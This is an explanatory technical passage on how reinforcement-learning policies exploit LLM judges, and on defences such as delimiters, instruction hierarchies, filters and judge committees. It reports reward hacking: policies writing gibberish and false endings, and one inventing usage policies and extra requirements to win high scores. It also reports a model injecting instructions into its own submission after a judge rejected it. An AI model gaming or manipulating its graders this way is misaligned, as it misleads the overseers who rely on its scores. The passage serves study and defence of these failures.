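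Testing a judge on fixed responses shows what it would accept, but a policy may never write those responses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, when they trained a 7B policy on mathematics. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and an LLM judge rechecked the answers that the checker rejected. The researchers compared an off-the-shelf 1.5B judge with a version they had fine-tuned to grade better. After fine-tuning, the judge recognised 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

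The policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge. Its reward jumped after about 450 steps, and grades from GPT-4o, used as a check, later fell steeply. The policy was writing either a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. In tests on fixed responses, the unmodified model had also accepted meaningless symbols, on 23.6% of problems, close to the fine-tuned judge's 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to find that weakness.

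They had more success with xVerify, a judge trained to output a verdict without writing out its reasoning. In a training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. A misleading answer has more opportunity to steer judges that write out their reasoning first, which may explain the difference.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues propose that two rates determine which flaw a policy exploits first: how often the policy produces a pattern, and how often the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two the pattern's exposure. Multiplied by the number of responses per training step, it gives the number of times per step that the judge can be expected to reward the pattern:

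exposure per step = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. If a policy writes 256 responses per step, 2% of them show one pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 70% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.70, or about 3.6 rewarded responses per step. If a second pattern appears in only 0.5% of responses but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is about 1.2. The second pattern reveals a worse flaw in the judge, but the policy is likely to exploit the first one sooner.

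To test this, Lyu and colleagues took 14 known patterns, including stray symbols, openers and bare claims to be correct, and measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 maths problems. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never produced any of the patterns, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of these with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three such starting policies, varying the proportions so that every pattern appeared once at each level. This separates the policy's habits from the judge's weaknesses, which might otherwise be correlated.

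The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies;
- nine runs tested three further judges on hard problems;
- three control runs used a policy without seeded patterns.

The judge's verdict was the only reward. Every ten steps, the researchers also graded 200 answers with a rule-based checker. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that fit the pattern, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

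Policies exploited a pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and its production rate. It had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest production rate in two. In five runs it had neither, so exposure identified the pattern where neither rate did alone.

The 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs address this by each starting from a different policy. These runs used only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that one of the two rates would point to the wrong pattern, and exposure pointed to the right one in all six runs.

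Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The judge rewarded each exploited pattern between 234 and 804 times before it counted as exploited, so a pattern that earns rewards twice as fast reaches that point in about half the steps. The fitted relation predicts that exploitation of the example pattern with an exposure of 3.6 would begin around step 75. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs.

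### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, all on hard problems. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread.

The explanation lies in how the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), turns rewards into updates. For each problem, the policy writes a group of eight answers, and the judge gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome, called the advantage, sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1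 − q)/7). An accepted answer therefore has the advantage

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the judge accepts one answer in eight, q is 1/8 and the accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, q is 3/4 and each accepted answer gets about 0.5. An accepted exploit is often the only success in its group on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts, so it gets the larger advantage. It gains little on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times in eight, because most of the group succeeds honestly.

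Rejections also matter. Each rejected answer has an advantage of about −0.35 when q is 1/8 and about −1.6 when q is 3/4. If q is treated as fixed, a pattern that the judge accepts 70% of the time has an average advantage of about +1.6 in the hard group (q = 1/8) and −0.1 in the easy one (q = 3/4), so training on easy problems would make the pattern slightly rarer. In general, a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group.

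The measured values were less extreme than these examples. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, which makes an accepted exploit worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems. The judges were no more lenient on the hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the seeded patterns in both sets. But the two sets came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

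Dividing by the standard deviation contributes to this amplification. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. A problem the policy solves 5% of the time counts more than twice as much as one it solves half the time. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division. Lyu and colleagues calculate that this would only narrow the gap, because subtracting the mean already favours a rare success. An accepted exploit would still be worth about twice as much on hard problems.

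The amplification also helps a policy learn from a rare correct solution, and removing it altogether would lose this benefit. *Beyond Variance* (2026) trains on hard but solvable problems to get this benefit. The advantage is the same whether the judge has accepted a real solution or an empty one, so the benefit depends on the judge being right about rare answers.

### Blocking one pattern

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the exploited runs with one pattern blocked throughout, to simulate the obvious repair of adding a rule that rejects a known exploit. The policy exploited another pattern in all four runs.

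In two of the runs, blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which pattern won, because the policy had been exploiting a different one. In the other two, blocking the original winner led another pattern to take its place, after only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure had predicted the new winner in one of these two runs. In the other, the predicted pattern never spread because its false-positive rate was 30%, barely above the 26% rate at which the judge accepted the policy's answers overall.

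A policy can also switch patterns when nothing blocks the first one. In one of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the starting policy wrote a lone punctuation mark in 2.5% of its responses, and the judge accepted 69% of these. It wrote "Thought process:" in 0.7%, and the judge accepted 86% of those. The punctuation mark had the higher exposure, and the policy was exploiting it by step 40. The policy was exploiting "Thought process:" by step 50, and this opener had replaced the punctuation mark by step 300. Once the punctuation mark filled most groups, the average answer was an exploit that the judge accepted fairly often, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could beat that average.

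Exposure therefore predicts which flaw the policy will exploit first, but not which one it will exploit last. Repairing only the most exposed flaw may leave a worse one, which the policy can find later if it still occasionally produces answers that trigger it.

### How far the prediction carries

The evidence on exposure comes from one 1.5B policy trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would leave in by accident. Without seeding, only 19 of 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step. None of the three control runs led to exploitation.

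Unseeded policies aren't necessarily safe, since the collapsed runs described earlier had no seeding. Scale may be part of the reason. The policy in Huang and colleagues' study wrote 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as in these runs, which gave rare patterns many more chances to earn a reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 coding runs and found that policies that cheated more often at the start didn't always reach the point of cheating in half their answers sooner. Sampling more answers per problem brought that point forward, and so did ordering the problems from easy to hard. Exposure can therefore be used to rank the flaws within a run, but it can't alone predict which of two differently designed runs will fail first.

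Some evidence suggests that rarity also matters for judges that grade with rubrics. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Their 4B policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They suspect the features in the other two settings were too rare for the policy to discover in time. Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread sooner, because training rewarded them along with the good work.

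Some judges gave the policy almost nothing to exploit. A small version of xVerify accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Lyu and colleagues also audited Qwen3.8-27B, a judge released in 2026, but didn't train against it because its highest acceptance rate for any pattern was 1.5%. Not all recent judges are this robust. Qwen3.6-35B, also released in 2026, accepted a single punctuation mark on 84.7% of problems. An audit like this covers only the patterns on its list, and a larger policy may find others.

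## Keeping the judged text from acting as instructions

A prompt injection gives the judge instructions or imitates part of its prompt, unlike the openers and punctuation marks in those training runs, which didn't tell the judge to do anything. Databases had a similar weakness long before language models. Programmers fixed it completely, but the fix depends on a property of databases that language models lack.

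### Why a database can separate commands from data

Suppose a website looks up customers by name. A careless program pastes the visitor's input between two quotation marks in a database command. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more text, the database treats the mark as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. The database may then reveal or delete records the visitor should not have access to.

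A parameterised query fixes this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go. The database parses this command, which settles what operations it will carry out. The program supplies the name separately, and the database never parses it. A visitor can still type a quotation mark or a command, but the database will only search for a customer whose name matches that text.

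A language model has no such placeholder. Software converts the judge's instructions, the task and the answer into one sequence of tokens, which the same network processes. No grammar determines which tokens are commands. The model learned in training to follow requests that appear in text, and whether it follows a particular request depends on the wording, position and context.

A defence has to mark the judged text in a way that can't be forged from within the text, and the judge has to treat anything marked as material to grade, not as instructions. Ordinary software can guarantee the marking. The judge model learns how to treat marked text from training, so it can fail on text unlike its training examples.

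### From delimiters to fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to put the answer between two fixed markers, called delimiters, and tell the judge that everything between them is material to grade. An answer can defeat this by including the closing marker followed by text that appears to come from the developer, much as the null responses on AlpacaEval did. Software can remove exact copies of the marker from the answer before the judge reads it.

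Randomising the delimiters makes them impractical to copy. The harness generates a new marker for each judgment after the policy has finished writing. A marker with 16 random hexadecimal digits has 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values, so the policy can't guess it, and the policy can't learn it during training because it keeps changing. But the judge doesn't compare strings exactly, as a program would, so it may treat text that only looks like an ending as a real one.

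Delimiters also mark only the two ends of the answer, and a false heading in a long answer may be thousands of tokens from either end. Some developers therefore mark the untrusted text throughout, such as by putting a rare character between all the words or a prefix on every line, so that a false heading carries the same mark as the rest of the answer. The marks alter the text the judge reads, which matters if the criteria concern code, layout or style. In a pairwise comparison, both answers need the same marks, since judges can penalise an altered answer heavily when the other is intact.

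Developers can also repeat the grading instructions after the answer, a technique called a sandwich, so that the last text before the verdict is their own. They may add a warning that the answer could contain attempts at manipulation. Both measures make the real instructions more prominent, but they leave the injected text in the prompt, where the judge may still follow it.

Chat models offer a more formal separation through message roles. The developer writes a system message, the user writes a user message, and tool results arrive in separate messages. Special tokens mark the boundaries, and well-built software prevents ordinary text from producing those tokens. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to resolve conflicting instructions with an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user message and both outrank text from tools.

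This ranking helps a judge only if its developer uses the roles. Many judge prompts put the grading rules, the task and the answer in a single user message, which gives all three the same rank. Moving the rules to the system message ranks them above the answer. But the hierarchy only settles conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't stop an answer from misleading the judge with a false statement.

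StruQ, a defence by Chen and colleagues, combines marking with training. It gives the model one field for instructions and one for data, separates them with reserved markers, and filters those markers out of the data. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data field contains an instruction and the correct reply ignores it. SecAlign, a successor, uses pairs of replies to the same input and trains the model to prefer the reply that follows the real instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

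Fine-tuning can train a model to ignore instructions inside marked text, which markers alone can't guarantee, but this is harder to do for a judge. A model that summarises emails can learn to ignore every request in them. A judge's verdict has to depend on the answer, so the judge must learn which kinds of influence are legitimate, and that is much harder to specify in training examples.

### What happens when researchers attack judges

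In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a framework that tests judges against manipulated answers. The current version covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models. The attacker controls only the submitted answer and can't change the judge's prompt or see a competing answer. A policy in training is in the same position.

For each task, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and the researchers checked that it was poor. In the scoring test, the judge rated this answer before and after the attack, and the attack succeeded if the score rose by more than any change in the answer's measured quality. In the pairwise test, the judge compared the poor answer with a good reference answer in both orders, and the attack succeeded if the judge failed to choose the reference.

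An attack that combined several simple injection techniques worked best on translation tasks, with a success rate of 94.6% in the scoring test and 51.1% in the pairwise test. But in the scoring test, even a tiny rise in the score counts as a success, and the pairwise figure includes mistakes the judge would have made without any attack.

The average change in score is more informative than how often scores rose. GPT-5, acting as judge, gave higher scores in 82.8% of cases across seven attacks, but the average rise was equivalent to only 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the figures were 92.1% and 2.6 points. One attack, which told the judge to disregard its context, raised that model's scores by an average of 8.6 points. As a group, models trained specifically as judges were no more robust than general models.

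Attack success also depended on the type of task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the pairwise success rate was 62% to 74% for summarising text or code and for writing code, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that a clear standard of correctness leaves less room for manipulation, but most tasks that need an LLM judge lack one.

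They also tested four of the defences described above on translation tasks in six language directions.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Reduction in percentage points | Honest scores preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 61.1% | −1.4 | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8% | −4.1 | 92.2% |
| Warning about manipulation | 61.8% | −2.1 | 93.0% |
| StruQ's format and filter, without fine-tuning | 59.8% | 6.5 | 84.1% |

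A negative reduction means attacks succeeded slightly more often with the defence than without it. The changes for delimiters, repetition and warnings are about as large as the normal variation between language directions, so these defences had no clear effect. StruQ's reduction of 6.5 points is also smaller than its standard deviation of 8.7. RobustJudge tests only defences that leave the judge model unchanged, so this result doesn't show how well StruQ works with its fine-tuning. Detectors and rewriting stopped far more attacks but also disrupted honest grading more.

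None of the attackers adapted to these defences, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. The residual success rates therefore probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

The wording of the judge's prompt had a much larger effect than the added defences. In one pairwise test, the attack made it look as if the judge had already completed the task. Of the three prompt templates tested, Arena-Hard's was the worst for Mistral-7B, which failed in 96.3% of comparisons with it and 37.5% with a shorter, bare template. Arena-Hard's was the best for Llama-3.1-8B, which never failed with it but failed in 73.3% of comparisons with a template from Google.

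Li and colleagues used these differences to search for a better template. They divided the prompt into components, such as the judge's role, the criteria and a requirement to write its own answer first, and changed one component at a time. They tested the versions on one language pair with OpenChat-3.5 as the judge, and kept whichever best resisted the attack. The resulting template cut Mistral-7B's failure rate under that attack from 96.3% to 14.2%. They describe it as consistently better than the existing templates, but on OpenChat-3.5, the model used for the search, the failure rate was 14.2% with the new template and 3.3% with Arena-Hard's.

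The framework also includes a case study of PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud. Five standard injection attacks barely changed its scores for the one flawed answer tested. Adding long, irrelevant text to an optimised version of that answer sharply raised or lowered the scores, depending on the text's length. One answer isn't enough to show how common this behaviour is, and the service's defences aren't public.

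*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works on judge security and related topics and reviewed 45 in detail. It cites an earlier version of RobustJudge, which covered 12 models and found that the choice of prompt template changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The current version of RobustJudge shows a similar gap for Llama-3.1-8B, which, averaged over three attacks, failed in 1.1% of comparisons with Arena-Hard's template and 42.8% with Google's.

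Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time. Attacks succeeded 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, compared with 50% to 68% against open models. Attacks on the judge's own prompt succeeded 15 percentage points more often than attacks in the submitted text, which is a good reason to keep that prompt where the policy can't write to it. The strongest mitigation was a committee of seven judges with different architectures, which reduced the success rate to between 10% and 19%.

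A committee helps only if its members fail on different text. Another study in the review, by Shi and colleagues, used automated search to build injections that succeeded 89% to 99% of the time against open models. Injections built for Llama-3-8B also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet in 88% of cases and on GPT-4 in 79%. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but how easily the injections transferred suggests that seven judges may not provide seven independent checks.

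Attackers who adapt to a defence do better than those who reuse known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences. Reinforcement learning can also adapt to a defence.

### A policy trained against a defended judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came across such a case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They were studying whether judges that reason in writing before scoring are better sources of reward than judges that score immediately.

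The experiment used gpt-oss-120b as its gold judge, a stronger judge that doesn't supply the policy's reward and serves as the best available estimate of quality. The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for fine-tuning smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its score, a procedure called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how closely they matched the gold judge:

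reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

Here s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the small judge's prediction. A perfect match earns 1, and the worst valid prediction, which is off by nine points (81 when squared), earns 0. An invalid score earns −1. In practice, this stage mainly taught the judges to finish their replies in the right format.

The small judges then provided the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each reward was an expected score, Σ x · p(x), where p(x) is the probability the judge assigned to score x, so answers that would receive the same whole-number score could be told apart. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge periodically graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

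Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy, tested on Llama-3.1-8B at four strengths, didn't prevent it either.

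Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their gold-judge scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly to very high levels. From those scores alone, the reasoning judges would have appeared to solve the problem.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
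| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.859 | Rose to very high levels |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 0.893 | Rose to very high levels |

The agreement figures (1 is perfect) don't predict how training will turn out, since the 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the 4B reasoning judge did.

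When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the high scores came from an attack. In one example, the user asked for at least 350 words on which personal habits to change to succeed. The Llama-3.1-8B model, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, refused on the grounds that a platform policy prohibited such writing, and offered help with other topics. It then wrote a line that looked like the end of its response, followed by a comment praising the refusal, an invented usage policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for, and many repetitions of both. The model used this approach consistently in the 100 answers the researchers inspected.

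Liu and colleagues had already added several defences to the judge's prompt because policies in preliminary experiments had produced similar attacks. The prompt enclosed the answer between start and end markers and instructed the judge to treat everything between them as the candidate's output. It also instructed the judge to check for content designed to obtain a high score and to rate any such answer as very poor.

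The researchers then changed the format, content and structure of the gold judge's prompt, described the specific pattern it should reject, and added rules to the system message. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to follow an instruction hierarchy and resist prompt injection. The gold judge still failed to detect the attack. The study doesn't report scores for each modified prompt, so some may have helped a little. But the policy hadn't trained against any of these prompts, so its success didn't depend on the exact wording of the original.

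The gold judge's written reasoning shows where the defences failed. The judge treated the invented policy as a real rule and concluded that refusing was correct because the policy prohibited the essay. It also noted that the answer contained no adversarial content, then gave it a 9. The only evidence for the policy was inside the text that the prompt had told the judge to treat as the candidate's output.

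Better delimiters might not have helped. The false ending in the example didn't match the real end marker, so a filter for exact copies would have missed it, and a random marker would have been just as easy to imitate this loosely. The instruction hierarchy could do little, because the answer gave the judge a false reason to think that a refusal satisfied its rules and didn't need to order the judge to break them. The study did not test marking every part of the answer or fine-tuning the judge on attacks like this one.

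The attack may have worked on the gold judge, which never rewarded the policy directly, because the small judges were distilled from it. In learning to reason like the gold judge, they may have learned some of its weaknesses, in which case an answer that exploited a small judge's reasoning would also exploit the gold judge's. Reasoning judges trained without distillation led to ordinary reward hacking, which the gold judge could detect. Judges distilled from shorter reasoning also produced policies that scored lower with the gold judge on average. Both results fit this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly.

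### The same policy on a public benchmark

The attack also worked on a judge from a different model family. Arena-Hard-V2, the newer version of Arena-Hard-Auto, includes 250 creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy won 89.6% of these comparisons after a correction for style, about level with DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). Of the other models, only OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) was clearly ahead.

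On the benchmark's 500 hard prompts, which include software and mathematics questions, the same policy scored 39.1%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower than the Llama policy, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the starting models. The 89.6% therefore comes from one successful policy on one kind of task and doesn't show that every policy would find an equally effective attack.

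A second experiment produced a broader attack. The researchers trained another Llama-3.1-8B policy with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. For each prompt, the policy wrote a group of answers, and each answer's reward was the share of the others it beat. This took about six times as long as training with individual scores. The policy reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. Without the style correction, it reached 99.2% and 97.2%.

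This policy used repeated false endings and praise for its own work, and it also rewrote the task by adding detailed requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, so the competing answer could lose for not meeting requirements its author had never seen. RobustJudge found that pairwise comparison is usually harder to manipulate than individual scoring, but here it gave the policy another way to win.

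### Cases outside experiments

The policies in these experiments were small models that found an attack through many rounds of reward, but a more capable model can attempt one deliberately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes rare attempts to inject an LLM judge during early internal use. An earlier version of the model was working on a coding task and knew that a judge would accept or reject its submission. The judge rejected it several times, partly for valid reasons and partly because of an error in the harness. The model then put a simple prompt injection in its submission and identified it as an injection in its reasoning.

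Anthropic counted fewer than ten such cases and considered this kind of injection very unlikely to fool most language models. Its automated monitoring found none by the final version of Mythos Preview. The cases are too few and their circumstances too unusual to indicate much about how often models behave this way, but they show that a model can try to manipulate a judge without first learning a successful attack from that judge's rewards.

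In 2025, it came to light that some authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their scientific papers, using white or very small type to ask for a favourable review. A human reader would probably miss such text, but software that extracts the words from a file usually discards their colour and size, so the model receives the hidden sentence with the rest of the paper. The authors didn't need access to the reviewer's prompt, only a reasonable guess that someone would give the paper to a language model.

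### Why low injection rates on agent benchmarks may not carry over

Recent frontier models resist many known injections. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked across several models. Against Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, the success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for the most robust and between 24% and 53% for most.

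These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports results for an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models, using the same 40 coding scenarios later used in the test. Without additional detectors, 56.9% of its attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 86.9% against Fable 5 and 90.9% against Opus 5.

The figure for Fable 5.1 partly reflects an older model, because Anthropic's safety classifiers redirected many requests to Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those may not have been the hardest requests, since the classifiers had redirected the others. Attacks did succeed on requests that Opus 5 and Fable 5 answered themselves.

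Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real use, because real attackers usually don't know the target system in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. A policy in training faces neither obstacle. It submits answers to the same judge throughout the run, and each score affects what it writes next. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the policy submitted at least 1,024 answers per step, or more than a million by step 1,100.

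A low average attack success rate still limits exposure. But a few phrasings can work often even when the average is low, and a fixed benchmark covers only attacks that people have already collected.

Judging also differs from the task in Gray Swan's benchmark, which measures whether an agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data or deleting files, because of text unrelated to the user's request. Safety training gives a model several reasons to refuse such actions, but awarding a high score looks harmless and is one of a judge's normal outputs. An agent can also ignore an instruction in an email and still finish its task, but a judge has to consider the whole answer. To reject the invented usage policy, gpt-oss-120b would have had to check whether the claim was true, as well as decline to follow instructions in the answer.

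## Cleaning and shortening what the judge reads

Delimiters and message roles leave every word of the answer in the judge's prompt. The harness can also change what reaches the judge by deleting characters, rejecting suspicious answers, having another model rewrite them, or passing on only part of what the policy wrote. Removing more text reduces the room for manipulation but also gives the judge less of an honest answer to grade.

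### Fixed rules

Fixed rules can clean or reject an answer before the judge reads it. Common rules strip invisible characters, hidden markup such as white text, and the special tokens that mark chat roles. Others reject empty answers or limit their length. These rules take little compute, and instructions in the answer can't turn them off.

Cleaning and shortening work best against character-level tricks. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, attacked Laya, a small open model that chooses among named options instead of writing a verdict. Inserting an invisible space after every character made one version of Laya lose 72% of the answers it had previously got right. Across 12 such tricks, a broad cleaning program cut the average loss from 34.9% to 1.5% without changing accuracy on untouched text. Khan and P wrote the program with the list of attacks in mind, so this result is close to a best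 case.

Rules against sentences did worse. Khan and P wrote a second program based on only some of their attacks and froze it before testing it on the others. It cut the success rate of the sentence attacks they had used from 22.9% to 6.5%, but the rate for newly worded ones fell only from 36.8% to 27.0%. An attacker who could pick the best of 34 new strings for each item succeeded 84.2% of the time, while a single string succeeded 18.3% of the time on average.

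The benefit also depends on the judge. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues repeated their test of short answers after discarding every string that contained a special symbol, a role marker, a verdict word or a phrase announcing an answer. The failure rate of Omni-Judge, a specialised judge built on Llama, fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because it also failed on ordinary words. One everyday word followed by a comma made it approve 50% to 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

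A rule against empty answers would have blocked most of the wrong answers that Qwen3-30B rewarded in training. But when a rule blocked a policy's most-used exploit, the policy switched to another, so banning empty answers may only postpone the problem.

A length cap limits padding, which made scores erratic in Li and colleagues' RobustJudge tests of Alibaba's grading service. The service's stronger version gave one flawed answer an overall score of about 1 out of 10 when it was padded to 1,005 and 1,585 characters, but about 8 at 2,000. The cap should reject long answers rather than truncate them, since truncation keeps any padding at the start. Khan and P found that 300 words of filler promoting the attacker's preferred option worked on 50% of items when placed before the real text and on 14% when placed after it.

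Cleaning can also damage honest answers. The standard Unicode normalisation in Khan and P's broad program turns 10² into 102, and such programs delete an invisible character used in Persian spelling. Filters for suspicious phrases are riskier still. To catch demands for a score, one published filter looks for the word "give" followed by a digit, but this also matches "give 5 mg" in a medical answer, and deleting the match would remove the dose.

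The last rule is to parse the judge's reply as safely as an agent's output, by reading the verdict from one designated field. A parser that searches the whole reply for anything that looks like a score might find one the judge quoted from the answer.

A judge's verdict can be in the required format and still be wrong. *Nudge the Judge* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 open-source applications built on Jev, a commercial model that can return only answers of a type its caller defines. Manipulated text changed the application's decision in 81.5% of 2,273 test cases, while Jev's replies kept to the required format. In a trading program, text on a web page lowered Jev's confidence in a correct risk warning from 0.70 to 0.16. The program ignored anything below 0.5, so it discarded the warning.

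### Detectors

A detector flags answers that appear to contain an attack, and the harness then withholds the reward or sends the answer to a person for review. The detector can be a perplexity filter, which flags surprising text, or a classifier, which is a small model fine-tuned on examples of attacks and honest text. It can also be a general language model prompted to say whether the answer contains an attack.

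*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a thesis from October 2026 (Maloyan, 2026), compares two of these defenses, a phrase filter and committees of judges. It reuses results from *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025), so the judges are older models, such as Gemma 3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The attack uses an evolutionary search with up to 1,000 model calls to improve its wording. It counts as successful if it moves the score by at least two points or reverses a pairwise verdict.

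| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None (Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge) | 73.8% |
| Classifier | 67.5% |
| Phrase filter | 63.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 58.4% |
| All three | 42.1% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five models | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven models | 19.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so the classifier had no clear effect. If the three filters worked independently, together they would leave an attack success rate of about 46%, close to the measured 42.1%. They therefore seem to catch partly different attacks, but even combined they did no better than a committee of three. The table doesn't show how many honest answers each filter rejected.

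RobustJudge measured how these defences affect honest answers on translation tasks. For the detectors, the last column below gives the share of honest answers that passed. Retokenisation instead breaks words into unusual pieces before the judge reads them, so its figure in that column shows how well the scores of honest answers held up.

| Step | Attacks that still succeeded | Reduction in percentage points | Honest grading preserved |
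|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole answer | 27.7% | 32.0 | 43.3% |
| Perplexity in five-sentence windows | 21.7% | 38.1 | 40.0% |
| Language model asked about attacks | 27.3% | 32.4 | 66.7% |
| Retokenisation | 16.8% | 42.9 | 29.7% |

Even the most accurate detector rejected a third of honest answers, which would then receive no reward in training. The share of honest answers that the detectors accepted varied widely between the six language directions, with a standard deviation of 23 to 30 points, so a developer would have to measure it again on other tasks.

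Perplexity filters suit attacks that look like gibberish. Al Masoud and colleagues cite F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.82 for one such filter against short attack phrases (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But the null response that copied AlpacaEval's template passed a perplexity filter with its win rate intact. The strings in *AdvJudge-Zero* have perplexities between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for many computer-optimised attacks. A policy tends to write text that language models assign high probability. A filter might have caught the policy that learned to write gibberish, but probably not the ones that learned to write "Thought process:".

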